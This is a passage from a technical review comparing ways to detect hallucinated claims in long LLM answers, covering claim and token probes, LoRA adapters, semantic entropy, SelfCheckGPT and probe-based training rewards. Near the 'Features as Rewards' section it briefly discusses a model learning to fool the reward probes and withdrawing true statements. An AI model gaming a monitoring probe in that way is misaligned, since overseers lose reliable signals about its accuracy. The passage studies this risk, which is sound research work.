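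For SelfCheckGPT, Han and colleagues asked the generator whether each claim was correct, given the text it had already written. The original method compares multiple samples, but they didn't do this, and their list of processing steps includes no extra sampling for this method. The probes therefore beat a form of self-assessment, which is a weak baseline on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B directly about errors in their own long answers, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.68, well below the same models' results on short trivia answers.

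One graph-based method, the closer of the two to the original SelfCheckGPT, combines the share of sampled answers that contain a claim with the model's stated confidence in it. The other is closeness, the measure that Jiang and colleagues found most accurate. On this evidence, a probe is about as accurate as a good comparison of several samples.

Semantic entropy compares multiple samples, which took so much computation that Han and colleagues ran it on only a random 20% of the test claims. This left about 350 to 430 claims for each Llama model and a standard error more than twice the probe's, so small differences between the two methods are unreliable. Han and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's weak results partly to the difficulty of writing a suitable question for a complex claim. Bouchard and colleagues later had the same difficulty with very small claims.

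Two other differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled claims, whereas the sampling methods needed no training on labels. But only the graph-based methods had an extra step that removed subjective claims, such as opinions about a person's importance. The probes' AUROCs generally rose when Han and colleagues added the same step, so the main comparison may slightly understate how well the probes do.

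### Discarding the claims with the lowest scores

To test whether probe scores could help readers decide which claims to ignore, Han and colleagues sorted each model's claims by score, discarded a growing share from the bottom and measured what percentage of the remaining claims were true. Before any were discarded, 71.4% of the 70B model's claims were true, compared with 56.1% for Gemma 2 9B, 54.1% for the 8B model and 33.5% for the 3B model. Accuracy generally rose as they discarded more claims. There is no curve of accuracy against the share discarded for the 405B model.

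These curves test only how the probes rank claims, so they can't establish that the probes are well calibrated. The conclusion that calibration improves with model size is also weak for another reason. Han and colleagues single out the 3B model as poorly calibrated because its remaining claims beat random guessing only after more than 70% were removed. If random guessing means 50% accuracy, this mostly reflects the 3B model's low starting accuracy of 33.5%. The 70B model was above 50% before any claims were removed. The 3B probe's AUROC of 0.726 was only slightly below the others, so its ranking was not much worse.

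The usual direct measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts n predictions into bins, such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share true in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If the claims in one bin have an average probability of 0.85 but only 60% are true, that bin has a gap of 0.25. A perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of 0.

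Srey and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC for probes on short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.82 but an ECE of 0.22, so its probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points. Another probe used the model's uncertainty about its next token and how much the hidden states varied between layers. It ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but had a lower ECE of 0.15. These figures come from short answers, so they don't establish how well calibrated the long-form probes are. Until someone measures that directly, it would be risky to tell a reader that Vovin's fellowship has a 48% chance of being real.

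### Dependence on claim splitting, and newer models

One of the two main limits that Han and colleagues acknowledge is that the method relies on another language model to split the answer into claims. If GPT-4o mini misses a claim, the probe never scores it, and if the rewriting changes the meaning, the probe scores a statement that wasn't in the answer. Sampling methods that work on claims have the same weakness.

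The other limit is that the probe scores each claim separately. In the Vovin biography, one claim is that he is a professor of Japanese and Korean, and another is that he works at Davis. Both describe the same job, so strong evidence against one should lower the reader's trust in the other, but the probe can't take this into account. It also can't use a claim's position in the answer, although Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies. Han and colleagues suggest that modelling the links between claims could improve the scores.

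Later work has tested claim probes on newer models, but not on larger ones. Srey and colleagues used Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B to write about people, books, cities, films and other subjects, and GPT-5.4 mini labelled the claims. For Qwen, a linear probe trained on 64 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.65 on other claims from the same set, rising to 0.72 with 128 training claims and 0.78 with 256. The 0.78 is higher than the 0.736 of Han and colleagues' 8B probe, but that probe was tested on a different subject from the one it was trained on. When Srey and colleagues applied their 256-claim probe to eight other sets of text, mostly on subjects other than people, its AUROC averaged 0.62.

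## Token probes that flag invented names, dates and citations during generation

Obeso and colleagues use a token probe, which reads the hidden states that the generator computes while writing and scores each token as it appears. A claim probe can run only after the answer is complete and another model has split it into claims. A chat program could use the token probe to highlight an invented court case before the model finishes the sentence that cites it.

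### Marking entities in an answer

A probe that scores tokens needs a label for every token, but atomic claims are hard to map back onto tokens because rewriting a claim changes its words and several claims can share the same words. Obeso and colleagues therefore label entities: names of people, organisations and places, as well as dates, quantities and citations. Each entity covers a definite run of tokens, called a span, so a detector can judge it as soon as the span ends. Obeso and colleagues assume that most false claims contain an invented or misused entity.

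The prompts were meant to elicit answers with many entities. They came from LongFact and a new set about ten times as large, LongFact++. The new prompts ask about narrow topics (such as viral DNA replication in herpesviruses), well-known people and landmark American court cases, or request text with references. Every prompt ends with an instruction to give as many specific details as possible.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then checks each answer using web search. It copies out each entity word for word, looks for evidence and labels the entity Supported, Not Supported or Insufficient Information. The last two count as hallucinated, so a true detail that Claude can't confirm becomes a positive example. A program then discards any copied span that doesn't appear exactly in the original answer. This removes entities that Claude made up, but it doesn't correct wrong labels on real spans.

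Under Claude's instructions, an entity must be both real and correct in its context. The University of California, Davis exists, but it should be labeled Not Supported in the biography of Alexander Vovin because he didn't work there. Entity labels can therefore catch many false statements about real things.

### Scoring every token

The probe takes a weighted sum of each token's hidden state, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and applies a sigmoid. The generator has already computed that hidden state, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. The hidden state also reflects the prompt and everything the model has written so far, whereas Han and colleagues' claim probe scores each claim on its own. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in its span.

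Training uses the same loss as the claim probes, cross-entropy, written CE(y, p) below. Here the label y is 1 for hallucinated tokens and 0 for the rest, and p is the probe's score. The full loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ × CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ CE(yₛ, highest p in span s)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all spans. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest, because most tokens lie outside any entity, have the label 0, and would otherwise dominate the first sum.

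The second part is needed because a span is often longer than the error in it. Suppose an answer says someone was "born in 2002" when the correct year is 2005, and the model splits the phrase into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only "02" is wrong, but all four tokens are labeled "hallucinated". If the probe gives them scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, their cross-entropies are 3.00, 3.00, 2.30 and 0.11. The total is 8.40 before weighting, a heavy penalty for a probe that has found the error. Training on this term alone would push up the scores of "born" and "in", which are just as common in true statements.

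The maximum term uses only the highest score, 0.90, so its loss is 0.11. If the date were true, this loss would be low only when every token in the span scored low. A score of 0.60 on "02" would then give a loss of 0.92, however low the other three scores were.

Obeso and colleagues raise ω from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the probe gets feedback on every token, which keeps training stable. Later, the maximum term lets it focus on the most informative token in each span.

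### Results on long answers, trivia and mathematics

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with probes trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. Most of these answers were long, and the rest were short answers to trivia questions. The tests covered new LongFact prompts, medical questions from HealthBench, trivia questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from MATH. The training data included nothing from HealthBench or MATH.

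Two of the comparison methods use only the generator's next-token probabilities. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and perplexity is high when the token it chose was improbable. As with the probe, an entity's score is the highest value in its span. The table gives the AUROC of each method, including a modified probe called LoRA.

| Model and test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
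|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, LongFact | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| 70B, HealthBench | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| 70B, MATH | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| 8B, LongFact | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| 8B, HealthBench | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
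| 8B, MATH | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |

On long answers, the linear probe outscored every comparison method by at least 0.09. It did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other common entity types. Its score of 0.854 on Llama 3.1 8B is also well above the 0.736 for Han and colleagues' claim probe on the same model, but the two tests used different text, units and label sources.

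The linear probe lost its lead in two of the 8B model's tests. On TriviaQA, token entropy beat it by 0.02 and caught 86% of wrong answers at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 76% for the probe. On MATH, semantic entropy was slightly ahead. Token entropy probably did better on TriviaQA because, in a short answer, it mostly measures uncertainty about the fact itself. In a long answer, it can also measure uncertainty about wording or about which fact to mention next.

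Two details of these tests may have raised the scores. The TriviaQA test kept only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five, so it left out borderline cases and was probably easier than ordinary trivia. MATH solutions contain no entities to score, so each solution was given its highest token score. Longer solutions have more chances to produce a high score. If harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, length alone could account for part of the AUROC.

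Semantic entropy also needed a substantial change to work on long answers. For each entity, the program took the part of the answer before it, sampled ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and used GPT-4.1 to group those with the same meaning.

This version can give correct text the maximum score, because after "She also appeared in" a model could name ten different programmes, all correctly. The earlier text can also hide an error. If the answer has already placed Vovin in California, most continuations may name a Californian university, and their agreement would look like confidence. Obeso and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but both suggest that 0.714 underestimates what sampling can do.

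The probe experiments didn't include SelfCheckGPT, or the entailment and graph-based methods that performed best in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. The results are therefore strong evidence that a trained linear probe beats next-token uncertainty on long answers, but much weaker evidence that it beats sampling methods in general.

### Adapters that improve detection but can change the answer

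A linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the hidden states. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a large model by training a small number of extra weights. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. They put these extra weights, called adapters, in every layer before the probe and trained them together with it. For the 70B model, adding the adapters raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.867 to 0.905.

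The result is no longer a purely linear readout, because the adapters change the hidden states that go into the final weighted sum. Some of the improvement may come from computation the adapters learned, so the 0.905 can't be taken as a measure of what the original model's hidden states contain.

The adapters can also change the model's answers, because detection and generation share one pass through the model and the altered hidden states affect the choice of the next token. With no constraint on the adapters, the 8B model got noticeably worse. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's answers above the original's in only 35.9% of comparisons.

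One way to limit this is to penalise the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the adapted model's. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models agree. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the adapted model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.087. A smaller shift, to 65% and 35%, gives 0.006. Training minimises (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × average KL divergence, so a larger λ keeps the adapted model closer to the original.

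| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Average KL | Win rate against original | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, default penalty | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The KL penalty kept almost all of the improvement in detection and prevented the damage. However, the main LoRA results mostly come from the default setting, a weak penalty based on ordinary next-token prediction. With that setting, the 8B model's answers still lost about two comparisons in three. The 70B model's 0.905 probably came with similar, unreported damage to its answers. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty for practical use, but they published the full trade-off only for the 8B model.

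### Missed errors and lost answers

Even with LoRA adapters, the probes caught only 68% to 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact and HealthBench answers, at a 10% false-positive rate. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

Some errors have no single wrong entity to flag. One model generated the phrase "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and Jackson are both real, and if the statement is false, the error may lie in the relation between them. Claude marked the whole phrase, which is closer to labelling a claim than an entity. Most spans are shorter, with half at five tokens or fewer and 90% at 13 or fewer. The method isn't designed to find faulty reasoning or statements that contradict a user-supplied document.

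A probe that runs during generation can stop a bad answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using LoRA probes with the KL penalty. If any token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". With the probe, the number of questions Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 761 to 191 per 1,000. Correct answers fell from 212 to 96, and wrong answers from 549 to 95.

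The probe therefore removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Across the five models, the reported rates imply a loss of 46% to 71% of correct answers. Obeso and colleagues put the loss at roughly half and call the trade-off impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy. Stopping at the first flag would work even less well for long answers, because the reader would lose everything after one wrong date.

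### A nonlinear probe on Qwen2.5-7B

If the linear readout limits detection, a more flexible probe might do better without any change to the model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of entity labels by comparing a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a small neural network that applies several weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them.

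| Test | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall at 10% false positives, linear | Recall at 10% false positives, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 69% | 70% |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61% | 64% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 74% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17% | 69% |

The MLP had the higher AUROC on three of the four tests, and the linear probe had the higher AUROC on HealthBench. But these AUROCs may be accuracies reported under the wrong name. Liang and Wang also report accuracy, and it matches the AUROC to four decimal places in all eight rows. The two measure different things, so a copying mistake is much more likely than eight coincidences. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how well the probes detect hallucinations, because accuracy is misleading when hallucinated tokens are so rare.

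The baselines look odd too. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.30 on TriviaQA, far worse than guessing, whereas Obeso and colleagues got 0.90 with it on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen was reading trivia answers written by Llama, which could explain part of the difference but wouldn't obviously reverse the ranking.

On the three long-form tests, the MLP improved recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which no other column duplicates, by only one to four percentage points. Han and colleagues' decision trees and Lee and colleagues' more complicated probes also gained little over a linear probe. The large improvement on TriviaQA would be an exception if someone reproduced it.

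### Probe scores as a training reward

Some of the LoRA models became more cautious without being trained to. When asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the original Llama 3.1 8B listed three detailed references. A version with weakly restrained adapters began a similar list, then wrote that it couldn't find the studies it had mentioned. Obeso and colleagues offer this as an anecdote. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, set out to produce such changes deliberately in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

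Prasad and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many outputs and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. For factual text, a good reward normally requires a web search for every claim, which is too expensive to repeat throughout training. They instead used searches to label a large dataset once, trained probes on the labels and computed the rewards with the probes.

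The model is Gemma 3 12B, and the prompts come from LongFact++. After the model writes an answer, one probe finds the entities and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the program shows the model the flagged entity and prompts it to maintain, correct or retract what it wrote. Two more probes score the result, one for corrections and one for retractions. The maximum reward is 0.95 for a successful correction and 0.65 for a successful retraction, so that the model doesn't learn to retract everything. A separate check by the original model gives vague replies no reward and unreadable ones a small penalty.

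None of the four probes is linear. The entity-finding probe is a small four-layer transformer. The other three are attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's hidden state before combining them. The experiment supports the idea that hidden states can supply a training signal, but it doesn't establish that a linear probe would be accurate enough.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, and most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The original model produced about 17.5 hallucinated entities per answer, and the trained model on its own produced 15.8, or 10% fewer. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it lowered the number to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 percentage points. The text after a correction contained fewer errors, perhaps because the model avoided building on a mistake or wrote more cautiously. The last 13 points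 come from errors that the corrections and retractions resolved, minus the harm they did to true statements. This result required the model to write 32 candidate replies for each flagged entity, and the probes helped choose among them.

Inserting corrections helps even without reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* web page reports a 24.9% reduction for the model without that training, from the effect on later text alone. The number of entities per answer also fell with corrections, from 63.6 to 59.1, so a small part of the improvement comes from making fewer checkable statements.

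When the text included corrections, 85% of the detection probes' flags were right, but the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinated entities. The trained model then corrected 22% of the errors the probes caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Before training, the model kept 29% to 44% of the true entities that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none of them, so it withdrew or altered nearly one true entity per answer. This probably happened because the reward scheme gave no reward for keeping a correct claim.

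Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, both labelled the training data and graded the final answers. If it makes the same mistakes in both roles, the probes can learn those mistakes and the evaluation will count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, although Goodfire reports no loss on standard benchmarks, which is true of most of them.

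Using a probe as a training reward could also ruin it as a detector if the model learns to satisfy it without becoming more accurate. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model that read the new model's text, so changes to the new model's hidden states could affect the reward only by changing what it wrote. After training, the reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy's hidden states or the new model's. That check covered one 360-step training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could still teach the model to fool the probes.

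## Two direct tests of probes against sampling

Han and colleagues altered SelfCheckGPT so that it no longer compared samples, and Obeso and colleagues left it out of their probe experiments. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a probe directly with SelfCheckGPT in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They scored the same claims from long answers with both methods, drawing 20 extra samples per prompt for SelfCheckGPT. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the result of a multi-sample check without drawing the samples. They tested the probes on question answering with answers of at most one sentence, so their results bear less directly on long-form generation.

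### One set of claims, scored both ways

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the LongFact prompts, split its answers into atomic claims, wrote Google queries for each relevant claim and judged the search results. They labelled a claim factual if the results supported it and hallucinated if the results contradicted it. Obeso and colleagues also count details as hallucinated when no source confirms them, so the hallucinated claims in Qin and colleagues' data are probably more clearly false than theirs.

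Qin and colleagues applied SelfCheckGPT's prompting method to claims instead of sentences, using the usual 20 samples. A claim's score is the share of samples that support it.

The probe is an MLP, not a linear probe. They put each claim into a prompt that asks for "True" or "False" and gave the probe Llama's hidden states. They tried four inputs: the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the average over all tokens at that layer, the last token's hidden states averaged over every layer, and a blend of the last-token and all-token versions. They used a validation set to choose the input and to set every detector's cut-off, so even SelfCheckGPT needed some labels.

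The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50. In the last column, the trained detectors learned from LongFact claims only.

| Detector | LongFact | Biographies | Biographies, after training on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | 53.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Asking "True or False?" | 69.9 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Asking for reasoning, then "True" or "False" | 74.9 | 74.8 | – |
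| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 69.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| MLP probe | 74.4 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| RATE-FT | 79.6 | 80.9 | – |

Fine-tuning here means training LoRA adapters so that Llama's own "True" or "False" answer matches the label. RATE-FT, the paper's new method, adds written explanations and question-and-answer pairs built from the same claims.

When tested on the kind of text it was trained on, the probe scored 5.3 points higher than SelfCheckGPT on LongFact and 5.1 points higher on biographies. When trained only on LongFact, the probe scored 5.9 points lower on biographies, which put it 0.8 points below SelfCheckGPT. The fine-tuned model's score dropped by 3.5 points under the same conditions but was still 2.8 points above SelfCheckGPT's.

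The test set was small, probably about 542 claims but possibly only 271. Qin and colleagues describe their dataset as 2,711 factual and hallucinated claims, split 70/20/10 between training, validation and testing. That could mean 2,711 claims of each kind or 2,711 in total. The first reading fits better, because a pilot on 200 prompts produced 223 hallucinated claims, and at that rate LongFact's 2,280 prompts would produce about 2,500. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the 5.3-point lead has a standard error of about 2.7 points with 542 claims and 3.9 with 271. The lead is probably real, since it was about the same size on biographies, but the 0.8-point deficit on unfamiliar text is best treated as a tie.

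The labels may inflate the probe's score, because the probe can learn Llama's mistakes in judging the search results and SelfCheckGPT can't. The transfer test may understate the probe's performance. SelfCheckGPT has the same score in both biography columns, which suggests that its cut-off came from biographies each time. If the probe's cut-off came from LongFact, part of its drop in score could come from a badly placed cut-off rather than worse ranking. AUROC would have separated these explanations because, unlike balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

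Asking Llama once whether a claim was true worked surprisingly well, scoring slightly higher than comparing the claim with 20 samples. When Llama reasoned before answering, it scored 74.9% on LongFact, level with the probe, and this method needed no training. On biographies, the reasoning prompt scored 2.2 points lower than the probe trained on biographies but 3.7 points higher than the one trained on LongFact. Obeso and colleagues found direct questions much weaker on long answers, perhaps because their questions were about errors inside a running answer rather than about single rewritten claims.

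Balanced accuracy also does not reflect how rare hallucinations were in the pilot, where they made up only 8.5% of the claims. Suppose each detector is equally accurate on true and false claims and checks 1,000 claims, 85 of them false. With a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, the probe would catch 63 of the false claims and wrongly flag 234 true ones. SelfCheckGPT, at 69.1%, would catch 59 and wrongly flag 283. With either method, roughly four in five flags would be false alarms.

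Qin and colleagues repeated the LongFact experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe scored 79.4%, 68.4% and 77.0%. It beat the plain "True or False?" question by 4 to 7 points on each model. The published scores for these models don't include SelfCheckGPT, so the probe can be compared directly with it only on the 8B model.

### Output probabilities are not hidden states

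The same paper concludes that a model's "internal states" alone can't reliably separate factual claims from hallucinated ones. This conclusion doesn't apply to probes, because Qin and colleagues use "internal states" to mean the probabilities of the tokens the model chose and the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Their probe reads hidden states instead, and it scored 74% to 77% on familiar text in the same paper.

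They tested the two quantities on 223 claims of each kind. For each claim, they averaged the token probabilities over all tokens, over the one, three or five least likely tokens, and over the least likely 5%, 10% or 15%. They did the same with the highest entropies. None of these averages reliably beat guessing, and using only entity tokens didn't help. Their explanation is that token probabilities measure confidence in a particular wording. For example, a model could be confident that Alexander Vovin studied the Ainu language and still split its probability between "studied", "researched" and "worked on".

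The conclusion is too broad even for token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues both found that token probabilities do better than guessing on long answers.

### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

Qin and colleagues' probe needed claims labeled as true or false. Kossen and colleagues replaced such labels with semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's own answers. For each question, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and the program stores a hidden state. The model then writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1.0, and the program computes their semantic entropy, which can range from 0 to 2.30. Nobody has to know which answer is right, so any list of suitable questions could supply training data.

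The probe predicts whether the entropy is high or low, so the program has to cut the range in two. It picks the cut-off that minimises

Σ (H − mean of the low group)² + Σ (H − mean of the high group)²

where H is a question's semantic entropy, the first sum runs over the questions below the cut-off and the second over those above it. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61 and 2.30. A cut between 0.50 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.37, while every other cut gives at least 1.46. The questions at 0, 0.33 and 0.50 therefore count as low and the other two as high.

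Logistic regression then learns to predict "high" from the stored hidden state. The trained probe needs only one answer. A version that reads the last token of the question needs no answer and predicted semantic entropy only slightly less well.

Kossen and colleagues used three sets of general questions (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ Open) and one of biomedical questions (BioASQ). Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave answers of about 15 characters. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote the paper's "long-form" answers, which are single sentences of about 100 characters.

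On short answers, the probes were good at distinguishing high semantic entropy from low, with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They also responded correctly to a change absent from their training data. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predicted probability of high entropy fell too.

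To test whether predicting entropy helps to find wrong answers, Kossen and colleagues also trained accuracy probes, which have the same form but learn from labels of whether each answer was correct. On the kind of questions used in training, the two performed about equally. The semantic entropy probe's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher, depending on the model. On question sets that neither probe had trained on, the semantic entropy probe scored higher for every model, by 0.077 to 0.105 on short answers, 0.022 on Llama 2 70B's one-sentence answers and 0.062 on Llama 3 70B's.

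One possible explanation is that an accuracy probe learns which subjects the model tends to get wrong, which helps on similar questions but not on others. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so the hidden states may represent it in much the same way whatever the subject. Kossen and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it directly.

The probes still did slightly worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They also did worse than P(True), which needs the same ten samples.

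A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would still miss errors that a model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined this problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

The problem also appears on ordinary trivia, though not equally in every model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled semantic entropy with a linear probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy near 0, and the probe often gave those wrong answers a higher risk. The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on Qwen3 4B (0.888 to 0.844), and the two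 tied on Gemma 3 4B. Semantic entropy scored higher on Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 to 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 to 0.750). The two methods' scores correlated only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.54, and combining them generally worked better than using either alone.

### What a matched test on a large model would need

Qin and colleagues' probe beat sampling on familiar text, whereas Kossen and colleagues' probes did worse than sampling. One likely reason is answer length, since samples of a one-sentence answer all address the same fact, but many samples of a long answer omit the fact being checked. On unfamiliar text, neither experiment found that a probe trained on truth labels beat sampling. Kossen and colleagues also found that the training target affects how much worse a probe performs when the questions change.

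None of this settles how a linear probe compares with SelfCheckGPT on long answers from a large model. To settle it, both methods would have to score the same atomic claims, taken from the model's own answers and labelled by a different, stronger model. The sampling could follow *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which draws 25 answers to each prompt and uses them both for SelfCheckGPT's prompting method and for a claim-level version of semantic entropy. In the entropy version, an NLI model decides whether each sample supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy of the 25 verdicts. The entropy is 0 both when all 25 samples contradict the claim and when all 25 support it, so it can't distinguish the two cases. SelfCheckGPT's average can, which is a good reason to include SelfCheckGPT in its original form. The test should also include claim-response entailment,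 the default that Bouchard and colleagues recommend.

Tests should vary the number of samples, because a probe looks more efficient against 20 samples than against five. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), SelfCheckGPT's prompting method had the same area under the precision–recall curve, 0.54, with five samples and with 20 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a set of web questions, but its run time rose from 8.4 to 14.1 seconds.

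The test would also need a subject absent from the probe's training data, because probes can perform much worse on unfamiliar text. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how well probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked longer outputs, such as news summaries and answers to biomedical questions, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. A probe on the middle layer scored 0.32 when trained on the same dataset and 0.03 when trained on others. With labels from a language-model judge, the score fell less, from 0.33 to 0.14.

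Finally, the test would have to be larger than Qin and colleagues'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in balanced accuracy, it would need roughly 600 true and 600 false claims, and more if many came from the same answers.

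## How the training data decides what a probe can do

Qin and colleagues' probe did worse on biographies when it was trained only on LongFact claims, even though the underlying model was the same. Anyone building a probe therefore has to decide how long the training answers should be, how many subjects they should cover, who should label them and how many labels are enough.

### Short answers or long ones

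Short answers are much easier to label than long ones. A trivia question comes with its correct answer, so a program only has to compare the model's answer with it, whereas labeling a long answer requires a search for every entity. Obeso and colleagues tested whether short answers could replace long ones as training data. They trained some linear token probes only on TriviaQA answers and others only on LongFact answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, using several training set sizes and three random seeds for each size.

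Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes improved as more trivia answers were added, but they stayed about 0.10 behind the probes trained on long answers at every training size.

A gap of 0.10 is large here. If the probes trained only on long answers did about as well as the main 8B probe (0.854), the trivia-trained probes scored roughly 0.75. Perplexity and token entropy, which need no labels, scored about the same on that test.

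Obeso and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two kinds of data, not to the limits of a linear probe. For instance, each TriviaQA question has a single labelled answer, which the model gets either always right or always wrong. A long answer contains dates, citations and names in running text, including many that the model gets right only some of the time.

The comparison matched the number of answers but not the number of labels. One long answer can contain dozens of labelled entities, and Prasad and colleagues counted about 64 per answer from Gemma 3 12B. The trivia-trained probes therefore learned from far fewer labels, which could explain part of their deficit. It can't easily explain all of it, because the probes with more labels still did slightly worse on trivia. A comparison with equal numbers of labelled entities would separate the effect of the number of labels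 from the effect of the type of answer.

Training on both trivia and long-form answers gave the best overall results, so trivia labels are a useful addition to long-form labels but a poor substitute for them.

### Varied subjects or only biographies

Han and colleagues trained their main probes on LongFact claims about many topics, then tested them on biographies. For Llama 3.1 8B, they also trained probes on biographies and tested them on LongFact. The table gives the highest AUROC they marked for each case. Validation scores are for the same kind of claims as the training data, and test scores are for the other kind.

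| Training claims | Validation | Test on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Biographies | 0.862 | 0.711 |

When each probe was tested on the other's dataset, the LongFact probe's score fell by 0.05 and the biography probe's fell by 0.15. Han and colleagues conclude that probes trained on biographies generalise worse.

The biography probe's validation score is probably high partly because of how the data were split. In three-fold cross-validation, the claims are divided into three parts, and each part is scored by a probe trained on the other two. The claims were pooled regardless of topic, so claims about the same person could appear in both the training and scored parts. Suppose the training parts contain several false claims about Alexander Vovin. Since every claim about him includes his name, the probe could learn to give low scores to claims that mention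 him. It would then give the false claim about his fellowship a low score without detecting anything wrong with the fellowship.

This shortcut would work well on biographies because, as Min and colleagues found, a model can be far more accurate about well-known people than about obscure ones. It is useless on LongFact claims about other subjects. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could have by keeping all the claims about each person in the same part of the data split.

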